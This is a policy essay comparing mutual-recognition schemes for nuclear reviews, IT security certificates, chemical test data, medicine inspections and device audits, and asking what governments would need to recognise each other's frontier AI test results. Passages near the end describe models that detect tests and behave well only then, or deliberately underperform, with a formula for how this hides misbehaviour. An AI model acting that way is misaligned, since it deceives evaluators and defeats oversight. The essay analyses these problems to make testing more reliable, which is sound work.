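The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) agreed in August 2019 to cooperate on advanced and small reactors. Companies hope to sell these reactors as standard designs in several countries, which is difficult if each regulator asks for different changes.

A company that wants to build in both countries proposes a topic. The regulators agree on a work plan, and the company sends both of them the same documents. Their staffs exchange questions and findings and write a joint report. Neither regulator is the permanent lead. If their rules or conclusions differ, the report can record the difference, and each regulator follows its own law. The report binds neither of them and the company still needs a licence in each country, so there is no vote and no appeal from one regulator to the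 other.

Terrestrial Energy went through such a review for the IMSR, a reactor it was developing that is cooled by molten salt. The regulators selected the design in December 2019 and completed the joint review in 2022. They examined how the company identified the events that could start an accident, such as a failed pump or a blocked channel, rather than the whole reactor. Both countries require a list of such events, and most later safety analysis builds on it. Both regulators gave Terrestrial early comments on a method it would need for both applications, but the review did not certify the reactor.

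Answering this one question took about two and a half years, although the staff presumably didn't work on it continuously. The regulators have since moved on to the BWRX-300, a GE Vernova Hitachi design that is closer to construction, and the British nuclear regulator joined their cooperation in 2024. Canada licensed construction of the first one, in Ontario, in April 2025. A month later the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US public power company, applied to the NRC to build one.

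AI institutes could jointly review methods that a developer reuses across models. The method for producing a safeguards-reduced model is a good candidate, because a flaw in it would mislead every institute that receives the model. Two or three institutes could examine it between launches, when the developer's staff have more time and there is no unreleased model to leak. Their findings would be useful for every later model made the same way.

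A nuclear regulator that doubts a joint report can refuse the licence, and nobody will build the reactor in its country. Most AI institutes have no equivalent power. Even a government with the power to ban an AI model could not reliably keep it out once anyone can download the weights, and people elsewhere could still use the model to attack that country's computers.

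## Mutual recognition of tests in computer security, chemicals and medical manufacturing

Governments have made mutual recognition agreements for security software, chemicals, medicine factories and medical devices, even though signing one means agreeing in advance to trust work that is often done by laboratories their own staff will never visit. A government that relies on a lead authority, by contrast, can still look at each case before it accepts the lead's work.

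### The parts of a recognition agreement

Suppose that Norway and Chile agree to accept each other's tests of bicycle helmets. The agreement needs five parts:

- **A common method.** Both countries drop the helmet from the same height onto the same surface and measure the same force. Otherwise a helmet could pass in Chile and fail in Norway.
- **Approved laboratories.** Each country names the laboratories whose results count, so a manufacturer can't get its pass from anybody with a ladder.
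- **Checks by peers.** Norwegian experts examine how Chile approves and supervises its laboratories, and Chilean experts do the same in Norway. They repeat this every few years.
- **A defined scope.** The agreement covers bicycle helmets. A motorcycle helmet needs different tests, which the two countries may not trust each other to run.
- **A right to refuse.** If helmets that passed in Chile start cracking in Oslo, Norway can stop accepting them.

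Two countries that check each other need only two assessments. Ten countries that each assessed the other nine would need 90, or only ten if a joint team visited each country once. Large systems therefore tend to share assessments, which means each member has to trust the team as well as the country it visited.

A government's right to refuse another's test results is the hardest part of a mutual recognition agreement to design. It has to be broad enough that a government can reject results it has good reason to doubt. But if it is too broad, manufacturers can't count on recognition and may run the second test anyway.

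### Common Criteria: security certificates for IT products

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, smart cards and encrypted drives. The manufacturer states what the product protects and which threats it should resist. A licensed laboratory, usually a private company, tests those claims. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

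More than 30 countries accept certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), but only some of them also issue certificates. Cyprus joined as an accepting member in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. The UK stopped issuing certificates in 2019 and now only accepts those from other countries. A country can therefore benefit from the system without paying for its own laboratories and certification body.

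A country that wants to issue certificates has to show that it can do so competently. Experts from other members follow some of its evaluations from start to finish, and the members reassess one another's certification bodies about every five years.

Recognition saves a manufacturer from paying for a separate evaluation in each country, but there seems to be no published estimate of the total saved. It would be hard to calculate, because many buyers would not have required a certificate if the manufacturer hadn't already had one.

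### Why the higher security levels stay closer to home

Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not necessarily that the product has more security features.

| Level | What the laboratory examines | Where the level counts |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1–2 | The product's functions, an outline of its design and the manufacturer's own tests | All CCRA members |
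| EAL3–4 | More of the design and how the manufacturer develops the product, with source code at EAL4 | All CCRA members until 2014, now mainly Europe |
| EAL5–7 | An increasingly formal description of the design, and resistance to more capable attackers | Europe, for a few types of product |

The worldwide limit used to be EAL4. In September 2012 the CCRA's management committee agreed that governments, laboratories and manufacturers would jointly write a collaborative protection profile, a detailed set of requirements and tests, for each type of product. The committee expected these profiles to make evaluations more repeatable and easier to compare. For products without a profile, it proposed to recognise certificates only up to EAL2. Two countries objected to that limit, but it became part of the new arrangement.

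The new arrangement took effect on 8 September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a summary by Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI. Members still recognise certificates issued under the old one. If a German laboratory evaluates a new product to EAL5 without a collaborative profile, an Australian agency has to recognise only the parts of the evaluation that belong to EAL2. The agency may read the rest and rely on it if persuaded, but Australia has not promised to do so.

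The profiles need constant maintenance. In late 2025, for example, the group responsible for encrypted drives was revising the instructions for individual tests and taking public comments on GitHub. The work is slow, but two laboratories are much more likely to reach the same result with instructions for each test than with a general instruction to look for weaknesses.

At the higher levels, the result depends more on which laboratory does the testing. The laboratory has to imagine what a skilled attacker would try, and a team that has spent ten years breaking smart cards will find things that a new team misses. Peers can check that a laboratory followed the method, but not easily whether it was inventive enough.

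Secrecy makes it harder for governments to check each other's security tests. From EAL4 upwards, the laboratory needs source code, which a manufacturer may be willing to show to one trusted laboratory but not to 30 governments. Some of the best attack methods are also secret, because a company has not yet fixed the weakness or because an intelligence agency uses it. A certification body may therefore be able to tell another government that a product resisted attack, but not which attacks it resisted.

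Governments also use the most thoroughly tested products for their most sensitive work. The damage is usually limited if a foreign laboratory wrongly passes an office printer, but if it wrongly passes a device that encrypts diplomatic messages, the state may lose its secrets and not find out for years. The CCRA therefore lets a member decline to accept a certificate for a product it wants to use to protect classified information. AI institutes face much the same difficulties when they test hacking ability or try to break safeguards.

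A smaller group of European countries went further with the SOG-IS recognition agreement (2010). It covers certificates up to EAL4 in general, and higher ones only in listed technical domains, such as smart cards. In these domains, the laboratories and certification bodies meet regularly to compare attack methods and agree on how to rate their difficulty. They can do this because there are few of them and they specialise in the same type of product. The EU's own certification scheme, EUCC, began to apply in February 2025 and is replacing SOG-IS within the Union.

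Even this closer group missed a serious flaw. In 2017, academic researchers found that a widely used software library on Infineon security chips produced weak encryption keys. An attacker could work out the private half of a key from the public half with a practical amount of computing. Certification bodies had approved chips with this library at high assurance levels. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. Because so many governments and companies had trusted the same certificates, one mistake affected all of them. One more national evaluation might not have found the flaw, since the next laboratory might have tried the same attacks.

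### Chemical safety studies: accepting data without the conclusion

In the 1970s, an FDA official became suspicious of a rat study from Industrial Bio-Test, then one of the largest toxicology laboratories in the US. Investigators found that the laboratory had invented results, and in 1983 a jury convicted three of its former managers of fraud. American regulators had used the laboratory's studies to approve pesticides and drugs.

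The FDA responded with rules for good laboratory practice, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, developed an international version. A laboratory must make one named person responsible for each study, keep the raw data and have separate staff check the work. The rules let an inspector reconstruct a study years later, but they cannot stop a determined fraud.

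The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system combines these rules with about 150 test guidelines, which describe how to carry out particular studies, including, for example, the number of animals, the doses and what to measure. Under the OECD's 1981 decision, quoted by Concawe, the European oil refiners' research association, data produced in this way "shall be accepted in other Member countries for purposes of assessment". Countries outside the OECD can also join. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa were full participants by the time of the OECD's latest savings estimate.

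Each country inspects its own laboratories. Teams from other member countries periodically watch the inspectors at work, so a regulator in Canada does not have to know a laboratory in Korea if it trusts the Korean inspectors. If the regulator doubts a study, it can ask those inspectors to audit it. It can also reject a study that did not follow the rules, but it cannot demand a new one merely because the laboratory is abroad.

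The words "for purposes of assessment" mean that members agree only to accept the data and still judge the risk for themselves. Data is the least demanding of the three things that one government can accept from another. For example, the EU decided in 2004 to stop the use of the weedkiller atrazine, largely because of groundwater contamination, but American farmers still spray it.

### How the OECD calculated its savings

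The OECD's latest estimate, from 2019, is that its chemical safety programme saves a net total of about €309.5 million a year. *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* bases this figure on April 2018 surveys of governments and three industries, records of OECD meetings, and published research.

| Item | € million a year |
|---|---|
| No repeated tests of new pesticides | 206.9 |
| No repeated tests of biocides, such as disinfectants | 61.3 |
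| Less testing of new industrial chemicals | 44.7 |
| No repeated tests of existing chemicals | 0.8 |
| Common formats for pesticide applications and government reviews | 4.2 |
| **Total savings** | **317.9** |
| Cost of the OECD's staff and of delegates' time and travel | 8.4 |
| **Net saving** | **309.5** |

Nobody can observe how many tests companies would have repeated without the system, so the OECD had to estimate it. For pesticides, the calculation is

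S = n × c × (r − 1) × q

where n is the number of new substances a year, c is the cost of testing one, r is the number of world regions in which companies sell it, and q is the share of foreign data that a region would otherwise reject. The OECD used 11 substances, €21.5 million each, 3.5 regions and a rejection rate of 35%. This gives 11 × 21.5 × 2.5 × 0.35, or €206.9 million.

The rejection rate comes from asking companies what would happen without the system, and few people now working in the industry remember a time before it. The saving on pesticides would fall to about €118 million if the true rate were 20%, and rise to €591 million if every region rejected all foreign data. The OECD considers its assumption conservative, which is plausible because countries with different test methods would probably reject more than a third of one another's results.

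The cost estimate is probably too low. It covers the OECD's staff and the delegates who prepare for and attend its 42 meetings a year, but not the national inspectors who check laboratories or the paperwork laboratories do to satisfy them. Governments would want reliable studies even without recognition, so some of that work would exist anyway. But a new system that had to set up inspections from scratch would likely cost more than 3% of what it saves.

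The programme would still save nearly €190 million a year if pesticide savings were at the lower figure of €118 million and costs were five times the estimate. It also spares about 32,700 laboratory animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone.

An earlier OECD estimate, based on data from 2006 to 2008, was €177 million. Part of the increase since then comes from including biocides, which the earlier calculation left out. Costs also halved as the OECD replaced many in-person meetings with conference calls.

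Nearly all the savings come from sharing data. Common formats for pesticide applications and for governments' reviews account for just over 1%. Pesticide tests are so expensive that saving a few weeks of an official's time adds little by comparison. Common formats would account for a much larger share if a product were cheap to test but took many hours to discuss.

### Medicine factories: 21 years to full recognition

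Regulators inspect medicine factories because they cannot test every tablet. They check whether a factory follows good manufacturing practice, which includes keeping rooms clean, training staff and investigating batches that go wrong. An Irish factory that exported to the US could expect visits from both Irish and American inspectors, who often wanted to see the same records.

The US and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections, but never fully implemented the agreement, according to FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023). They tried again in 2014, this time starting by finding out how the other side carried out its inspections.

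The FDA sent experts to observe the EU's existing Joint Audit Programme, in which inspectors from two countries audit the inspectorate of a third. They first watched auditors from the UK and Norway audit Sweden's inspectorate, and had observed 14 audits by March 2017, according to RAPS (2017), a professional society for regulatory staff. This let the FDA see the inspectors' standards and how frankly European countries criticised each other. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019), an account by the FDA's head of global policy, adds that the agency needed a confidentiality commitment from each regulator and had to check each regulator's rules on conflicts of interest.

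| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1998 | The EU and the US sign the first agreement |
| May 2014 | They start assessing each other's inspectorates |
| June 2017 | The EU confirms that the FDA is capable |
| 1 November 2017 | Recognition starts, with eight EU countries |
| 11 July 2019 | The FDA recognises Slovakia, the last of the 28 |
| 30 May 2023 | Recognition starts for veterinary medicines, with 16 countries |
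| 29 May 2026 | The FDA finishes assessing the veterinary authorities |

The EU took about three years to assess one agency, while the FDA took just over five to assess 28. The FDA recognized the first eight countries without waiting for the rest, so both sides could learn from real cases while the remaining assessments continued. But Germany, where the FDA had carried out more inspections than in any other EU country, was the second-to-last to qualify. Regional authorities are responsible for inspections in Germany, which probably made the assessment harder.

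Trust in a country's inspections of human medicines did not automatically extend to its inspections of veterinary medicines. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) lists Croatia and Malta in the first group for human medicines. Both were still missing from the veterinary list in September 2025. Abdoo explains that a different inspectorate often handles veterinary medicines, and the FDA would have to assess it from the beginning.

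The agreement still excludes human blood, tissues and organs. The two sides may add human vaccines and plasma-derived products later, and were working on this in 2025. Each side can inspect factories in the other's territory at any time but has agreed to do so only in exceptional cases. The trade article *Why does the FDA inspect in EU despite the MRA?* cites a clause that lets either side decline an inspection report in specific circumstances.

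Full recognition also benefited manufacturers. From the day the FDA recognised Slovakia, European importers could stop retesting human medicines made in the US if the manufacturer had tested and certified each batch. They could do the same for veterinary medicines from May 2026. The EU therefore had a valuable concession to offer once the FDA had assessed every member state, including small ones with few factories.

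### Counting the inspections avoided

In the first two years of the agreement, the FDA put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. In the same period, the EU carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA carried out 14 for the EU. In a report quoted by the trade article *MRA*, the FDA's drug quality office credited the agreement with a 25% cut in its routine EU inspections in 2019.

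The later numbers are harder to interpret.

| US fiscal year | Partner inspections | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 44 | Human medicines |
| 2023 | 190 | Human medicines |
| 2024 | 198 | Human medicines |
| 2025 | 61 | Human medicines |
| 2025 | 392 | Routine inspections for human and animal medicines and biological products |

The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from FDA quality reports summarised by RAPS, and the 61 comes from FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for 2025. The 392 comes from FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* and consists of 368 EU inspections and 24 British ones. The wider range of products explains some of the sixfold gap between the two figures for 2025, but is unlikely to explain all of it. FDA probably also counts different things as a recognised inspection in the two reports.

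None of these five figures is the number of inspections avoided. An Italian inspector's visit to a factory saves the FDA a trip if the FDA had planned to inspect it that year, but if the FDA had not planned to go for another three years, it gains information and saves nothing yet. The 157 is more useful because it counts inspections that the FDA put off after reading a partner's report, though the FDA may have carried out some of them later.

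The FDA still inspected 227 drug and device sites in the EU in 2025. The agreement does not cover medical device manufacturers, so this total does not show that recognition is failing.

EFPIA's *Annual Regulatory GMP/GDP Inspection Survey 2025 Data* (2026) reports 25% fewer inspections at the European trade association's member sites than in 2015–2019. For the first time in the survey's 23 years, no additional country began sending inspectors abroad. EFPIA surveys only its own members and wants fewer inspections, but this gives it more reason to complain about a rise than to exaggerate a fall. The survey cannot separate the effect of this agreement from that of other forms of cooperation.

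Some duplication has survived because of small administrative rules, which can limit how much a treaty helps. EFPIA found that some agencies' internal guidance requires them to carry out their own inspection at least every five years, regardless of other agencies' inspections. Others would not use a report because it described the scope in slightly different words or did not mention the type of inspection they needed. In one case, Singapore's regulator inspected a site and an EU country inspected it again the same year, with the same scope.

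In October 2025 the EU began letting its national authorities decide, case by case, whether to rely on FDA inspections in countries outside the EU and the US, such as India, and postpone their own. This could eventually save more than recognizing inspections done within the EU and the US, because a factory in India may supply both markets and neither regulator has local inspectors who visit it routinely.

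At the FDA's request, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, studied such agreements around the world. It found surprisingly little data on how well they worked, although some were many years old. The FDA agreed that it needed more than counts of inspections. The number of inspections would also fall if regulators stopped looking, so they would need to know whether they were still finding the bad factories.

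### The Medical Device Single Audit Program

The EU and the US assess each other's government inspectors. For medical devices, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US rely on private auditors instead. Under their Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), one audit of a manufacturer can serve all five regulators.

The regulators jointly assess the auditing companies and share the reports, so that none has to assess them alone. According to IMDRF (2026), the forum for the world's device regulators, an approved auditor then visits the manufacturer and sends its findings to the regulators. The auditor checks whether the manufacturer meets an international quality standard and the additional rules of every member country where it sells the device, and the manufacturer cannot leave any of those countries out.

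One audit against five sets of rules takes longer than an ordinary audit, but the manufacturer prepares its documents and receives auditors only once. Each regulator still decides how to use the report. The FDA, for example, can use it in place of a routine inspection, but carries out its own inspections when it suspects a problem. If an auditor finds fraud or a serious threat to public health, it must warn the regulators within five working days instead of waiting for the full report.

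Levy, Pilgrim and Loh (2026), consultants who advise device manufacturers, report that 7,357 facilities were taking part by June 2025, 4.2% more than a year earlier. Participation is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because Canada requires the audit for all but the lowest-risk devices and many manufacturers had to take part to sell there. The number of facilities also doesn't show how many separate inspections each one avoided.

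New regulators join in stages. An affiliate can use the programme's results and, after at least three consecutive years, can apply to become an official observer, according to MDSAP's application form. Membership is open only to authorities that control the sale or use of devices in their country and can enforce the rules, although the World Health Organization may be an observer. The EU, Singapore and the UK are observers too. South Korea, an affiliate, and the UK have both shown interest in joining the five, according to MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026). The trade association also sought manufacturers that would let European regulators watch combined audits under the programme's rules and the EU's. European officials are thus learning about the system by watching others work, as the FDA did with European inspectorates.

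Private auditors have a conflict of interest because the manufacturer chooses and pays them. Such audits failed badly in a European case outside MDSAP, in which the French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that audited its quality system. TÜV Rheinland had visited for years, but PIP knew when the auditors were coming. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. Joint supervision by five regulators should make careless auditing riskier for an MDSAP auditor, but a manufacturer determined to lie can still deceive auditors who do their job carefully.

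### Four ways of trusting someone else's test

None of the four systems requires one government to accept another's decision to let a product onto the market. The systems differ in what governments accept from each other and in the remedies for poor work.

| System | What members accept | How long trust took to build | If the work proves poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Certificates, usually up to EAL2 or for an agreed product profile | Five years, from joint drafting in 1993 to the first agreement in 1998 | Members can stop accepting a country's certificates, though it can still accept theirs |
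| OECD data acceptance | Study data | Three years to the 1981 decision, then eight more to agree on how to monitor laboratories | A regulator can request an audit and reject the study |
| EU–US factory inspections | Inspectors' findings | 21 years from the first agreement, or five from the second attempt | Either side can suspend an inspectorate or send its own inspectors |
| Single audit programme | Auditors' reports | About five years, including a three-year pilot | The regulators can withdraw an auditor's approval or inspect the manufacturer |

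The OECD countries made the smallest commitment of the four groups and reached agreement fastest. They agreed to accept only each other's data, so each government can still ban a chemical and has less to lose if a foreign regulator's judgement is poor. They also have the largest measured saving, which suggests that governments can remove most repeated testing without agreeing about risk, at least where the tests are expensive.

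Progress on factory inspections was slow largely because the FDA had to gain confidence in 28 separate organisations, which required visits. The method was less of an obstacle, since both sides already used broadly similar manufacturing standards. The EU still has to maintain this confidence. Its inspectorates went through nine joint audits in 2025, and an FDA representative attended all four meetings of the EU's inspectors that year, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026).

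Expelling or suspending a whole country is also a drastic step between allies, particularly if its other laboratories do good work. The smaller remedies are probably more useful in practice, because they let a regulator with doubts request the raw data from one study, or visit one factory, without starting a diplomatic quarrel.

All these remedies depend on somebody noticing the poor work, and routine checks do not always catch it. University researchers found the flaw in the Infineon chips, a sceptical official exposed Industrial Bio-Test, and surgeons' reports led inspectors to PIP. The researchers had access to the chips' public keys and the official had access to the details of a study, and neither could have found the problem from a certificate that showed only a pass.

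## What recognition of AI test results would require

No governments have yet announced an agreement to accept each other's tests of frontier AI models in place of their own. A developer, a group of policy researchers and a conference organisation based in Beijing have each suggested one in little more than a line. The conditions for such an agreement are harder to write than they were for pesticides or medicine factories, because an AI model can change within weeks and may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

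### Who has proposed it

Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (March 2024) argues for outside tests of the largest models, partly so that countries can develop shared standards and try out "Mutual Recognition agreements". The company did not say what the agreements would cover, but it said they would depend on tests that people broadly trust and legitimate outside bodies to run them.

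Anthropic also proposed testing in two stages. A quick automated test would cover many risks and err on the side of raising alarms. If it found a problem, a thorough test, probably led by experts, would follow. Governments could more easily recognise results from the automated test, because they depend less on who runs it. They could hardly recognise results from certain national security tests, which Anthropic expects to be classified and open only to particular governments.

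Other company proposals come close to recognition but stop short of it. In 2023, Anthropic's *Charting a Path to AI Accountability* urged the US government to require that outsiders test advanced models by attacking them before release. Either a central body such as NIST or many researchers with access would run these tests. OpenAI went further in a 2025 letter that asked California to defer to federal or EU arrangements. More recently, OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for a US-led forum to set standards, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported a US standards body, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Under such a system, other governments might be asked to recognise American results without having their own recognised in return.

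Thurnherr and colleagues include a table of possible joint work between UK AISI and the EU's AI Office. The two could recognise each other's evaluation results, accredit test developers in consistent ways, and use common methods for measuring risk. But each would set its own risk thresholds, and when a method was uncertain, both would interpret the results, deliberately duplicating that work. This amounts to recognising test data and perhaps some risk assessments, while leaving decisions to each government. They offer it as an idea for officials to develop, not as a draft agreement.

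The most recent proposal, which involves China, comes from the World Internet Conference. Its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, and then gradually exploring mutual recognition. Zeng Yi, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the work, and the contributors include Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution. In the paper's survey of 24 countries, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders. That is at most seven countries, and probably fewer are ready to recognise a test of a frontier model, because the indicator covers AI governance in general.

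The Network's members have taken the first step with their joint exercises. Britain and Australia took another in May 2026, when their institutes agreed to share information on models' abilities, work together on good practice and exchange research, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Each institute would need to understand the other's work before promising to accept it, and sharing information helps them do so.

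### The same model, tested hard enough

A certificate would have to identify the exact version tested, because a developer may have several versions of a model under one name, such as "Claude" or "GPT". The test report therefore needs a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if the weights do. It also has to record the safeguards, the standing instructions and the tools the model could use, since a developer can change all of these without changing the weights. A tester without access to the weights would have to get the fingerprint from the developer, so somebody has to check that it matches the model on the server.

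Governments would then have to agree which changes to a model make a test result invalid. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to explain how they decide that they have modified a model enough to require new disclosures, but each developer can set a different threshold. A recognition agreement would need one threshold for all developers. Otherwise, a developer with a looser threshold could keep using an old test result long after a competitor had to repeat the test.

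The testers must also have tried hard enough, and a reassuring result requires more effort than an alarming one. If a model completes an attack even once and the records are sound, the model is capable of that attack, and another government has little reason to repeat the test before acting. A failed attempt, however, may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt.

Even with perfect prompts, a few failures prove little. If a model fails in all n independent attempts, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

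u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. That upper limit falls to about 3% after 100 failures and about 1% after 300. An agreement could therefore set two standards of proof. Governments would accept a documented danger immediately, but would accept a reassuring result only if the tester had made a minimum number of attempts, allowed enough tokens and used a version of the model with reduced safeguards.

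### Keeping the test valid

The OECD can publish its test guidelines for chemicals because publication does not change how a chemical performs in the tests. Published AI test questions, however, can end up in the next model's training data and inflate its scores. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on unseen data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Blind tests like these give more trustworthy scores but make recognition harder, because a foreign government cannot judge questions it is not allowed to read.

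Governments could publish a test's specification and keep the questions secret. Britain and Japan, for example, could agree on the type of task, the difficulty and the scoring rules, and each write its own questions. They would then run both sets on several older models that anyone can download. If the two sets gave similar scores, either government could accept a result from the other's set without seeing the questions. They would have to repeat the comparison regularly, because tests that give similar scores for weak models may not do so for strong ones. They should also retire a test once every leading model passes it, because it no longer shows which model is more dangerous.

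Models that notice they are in a test cause a more serious problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of runs when it suspects nothing, and never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share a of the runs, the testers will measure

m = r(1 − a)

If the true rate is 10% and the model shows suspicion in half of the runs, testers measure 5%. If it shows suspicion in 95% of the runs, they measure 0.5%, and the model looks 20 times safer than it is. A report should therefore state how often the model showed suspicion, as Apollo did for Astra. That number is a minimum, because testers can count only the suspicion they detect.

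A model might behave well only because it can tell it is being tested, which is a good reason to leave alignment tests out of any recognition agreement for now. Tests of ability are somewhat safer to include, although a model that recognises one might deliberately do badly. An agreement could start with successful attacks on safeguards and hacking tasks that the model completed, since a model cannot fake either by behaving well.

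### Accrediting the testers

Common Criteria and the OECD system both rely on someone to check the laboratories, but AI testing has no established equivalent. In September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed one for the US in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*, published by the Federation of American Scientists. They object that safety claims currently rest on tests by the developer or by assessors the developer chose.

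The proposed clearinghouse would accredit private auditors against minimum standards, under direct government oversight. Developers that opted in would pay fees into a common fund, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each job so that developers could not choose a friendly one. This might also help new auditing firms stay in business, because their income would not depend on pleasing a few large customers.

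Such a clearinghouse would be useful to a foreign government, which could assess it once instead of visiting every auditor. That foreign government would still have to ask how independent the clearinghouse was. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and their proposed clearinghouse would also be subject to government oversight. Because the fees are voluntary, a developer that expected a bad result could choose not to take part.

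The proposal also does not settle who would accredit a government institute. UK AISI is unlikely to submit to an American clearinghouse, and CAISI would probably not accept British supervision. The Network's members could assess one another, as the members of Common Criteria do. Existing accreditation bodies could help with the routine parts of the assessment. IAF, their international forum, has joined a consortium on AI founded by the British accreditation service UKAS and the testing industry's trade body. Accreditation bodies know how to check whether a laboratory keeps good records and manages conflicts of interest, but those checks do not show whether it can find a dangerous ability in a model.

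Models with hidden abilities, like those suggested earlier for a joint exercise, could show how often an institute misses dangerous abilities, but the check would be expensive because it would need many hidden abilities. An institute would have to find 14 out of 14 before the assessors could be 95% confident that its miss rate was below 20%, and 29 out of 29 for a miss rate below 10%. With only 13, an institute that misses 20% of dangerous abilities would still have a 5.5% chance of finding them all. The Network could spread the cost by building one set of models for all its members, provided nobody told the institutes which abilities were hidden.

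The US process for classified cyber tests shows why the assessor and the standard-setter should be separate. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes putting federally funded research centres between the developers and the agencies. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. The agencies would still make the final decision. An outside assessor would make an American result more credible abroad, but a country without access to the classified benchmark would still have to take the result on trust. CEPA's commentary notes that governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments.

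### When a result should expire

A result needs an expiry date because models, tests and attackers all change. A simple rule would end recognition after 90 days, or earlier if one of these things happened:

- The developer changed the weights, safeguards or tools beyond an agreed limit.
- The developer began to sell the model for a new kind of use, for example as an always-on agent.
- A tester found a much better way to draw out the ability in question.
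- A serious incident contradicted the result.

The 90 days are only a suggestion. A shorter period would suit hacking tests, because new methods of attack appear quickly, and a longer one might suit tests of a model's chemistry knowledge. Alarming results should not expire on a fixed date. If a model could build a working attack in March, that result should stand until the developer shows that it has fixed the problem.

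If test results expired, the developer would have to repeat only part of its work, because the first tester could rerun a small sample of tasks and extend the result's validity if the scores had not changed.

### What EU law allows

The EU AI Act makes the developer responsible for evaluating a model that may pose systemic risks. The evaluation can be internal or external, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, so a developer may include a British or American government test in its evidence. The Act gives that test no special status, and the developer is still responsible if the test was poor.

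The code of practice goes further by requiring developers that sign it to use outside evaluators. CSIS describes two exceptions, for models similar to an existing model that is considered safe enough and for developers that cannot find suitable experts. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that signatories must also give outside evaluators free access. UK AISI has the expertise and independence that the code seems to require, so a developer could reasonably count a UK AISI test towards the duty to use outside evaluators. But a test of hacking covers only one of the risks in the code, and a test of a few days would be far shorter than the 20 working days described in the code as appropriate.

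The Commission can rely on a foreign test indirectly. A detailed British report could fill gaps in the information a developer has provided, which would remove one of the two grounds for an evaluation under Article 92, but the other ground, systemic risk, would remain. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, though it is unclear whether a foreign government's institute would qualify.

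Article 39 of the EU AI Act provides for something like mutual recognition. It lets an assessment body from outside the EU certify high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, if the body's country has an agreement with the EU. General-purpose models need no certificate before they enter the market, so Article 39 does not apply to them. The EU would need a new international agreement, and probably a change to the Act, to bind itself to accept British tests. A memorandum between the AI Office and UK AISI could not remove the Commission's power to investigate.

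The Commission could publish what it expects a foreign test report to contain without needing new law. Developers would then know in advance which results might spare them further questions. Such guidance would suit both sides better than a treaty while testing methods are still changing.

### How California defers to Washington

California's SB 53 is a working model of deference, although it is limited and operates within one country. It lets a developer meet the state's duty to report serious incidents by following a federal rule instead. Developers must still publish a safety framework and a summary of their risk assessments, even if CAISI has tested their models.

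The procedure has four steps:

1. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard for reporting incidents has to be substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter, and the document must aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
2. A developer that wants to use it declares this to the office.
3. From then on, the state treats the developer as compliant as far as it follows the federal standard. If it breaks that standard, it also breaks California law.
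4. If the federal standard stops being equivalent, the office must revoke the designation.

The third step would be especially valuable in an international agreement. California gives up its own requirement but keeps its power to punish. The EU already has part of this power, because it can fine a developer that gives misleading information in response to a formal request. The EU could therefore fine a developer that deceived UK AISI and then submitted the resulting report to the Commission.

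California compares rules, however, whereas a recognition agreement would have to compare the quality of tests. Officials can fairly easily tell whether a federal deadline for reporting an incident is as strict as California's 15 days, but deciding whether a CAISI hacking test is as thorough as a British one requires staff who could have run the test themselves.

The law also defers to the federal government in a second, less careful way. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, or where federal law overrides it. If a testing agreement with CAISI barred the developer from publishing certain findings, the contract might override the state's requirement to disclose them, even if no federal rule offered equivalent protection. Other governments should avoid copying the contract exception, since it would let the two parties to a private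 agreement decide what another government may learn.

### A British cyber test in Brussels

Suppose UK AISI tests a new American model before launch. With its safeguards off, the model takes over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. The developer lets UK AISI send the full report to the Commission, which must decide how much of it to use.

| What the report must contain | What the Commission could accept | What it must still decide |
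|---|---|---|
| The model's fingerprint, safeguards, tools and test dates | UK AISI tested this version | Whether customers in the EU get the same version |
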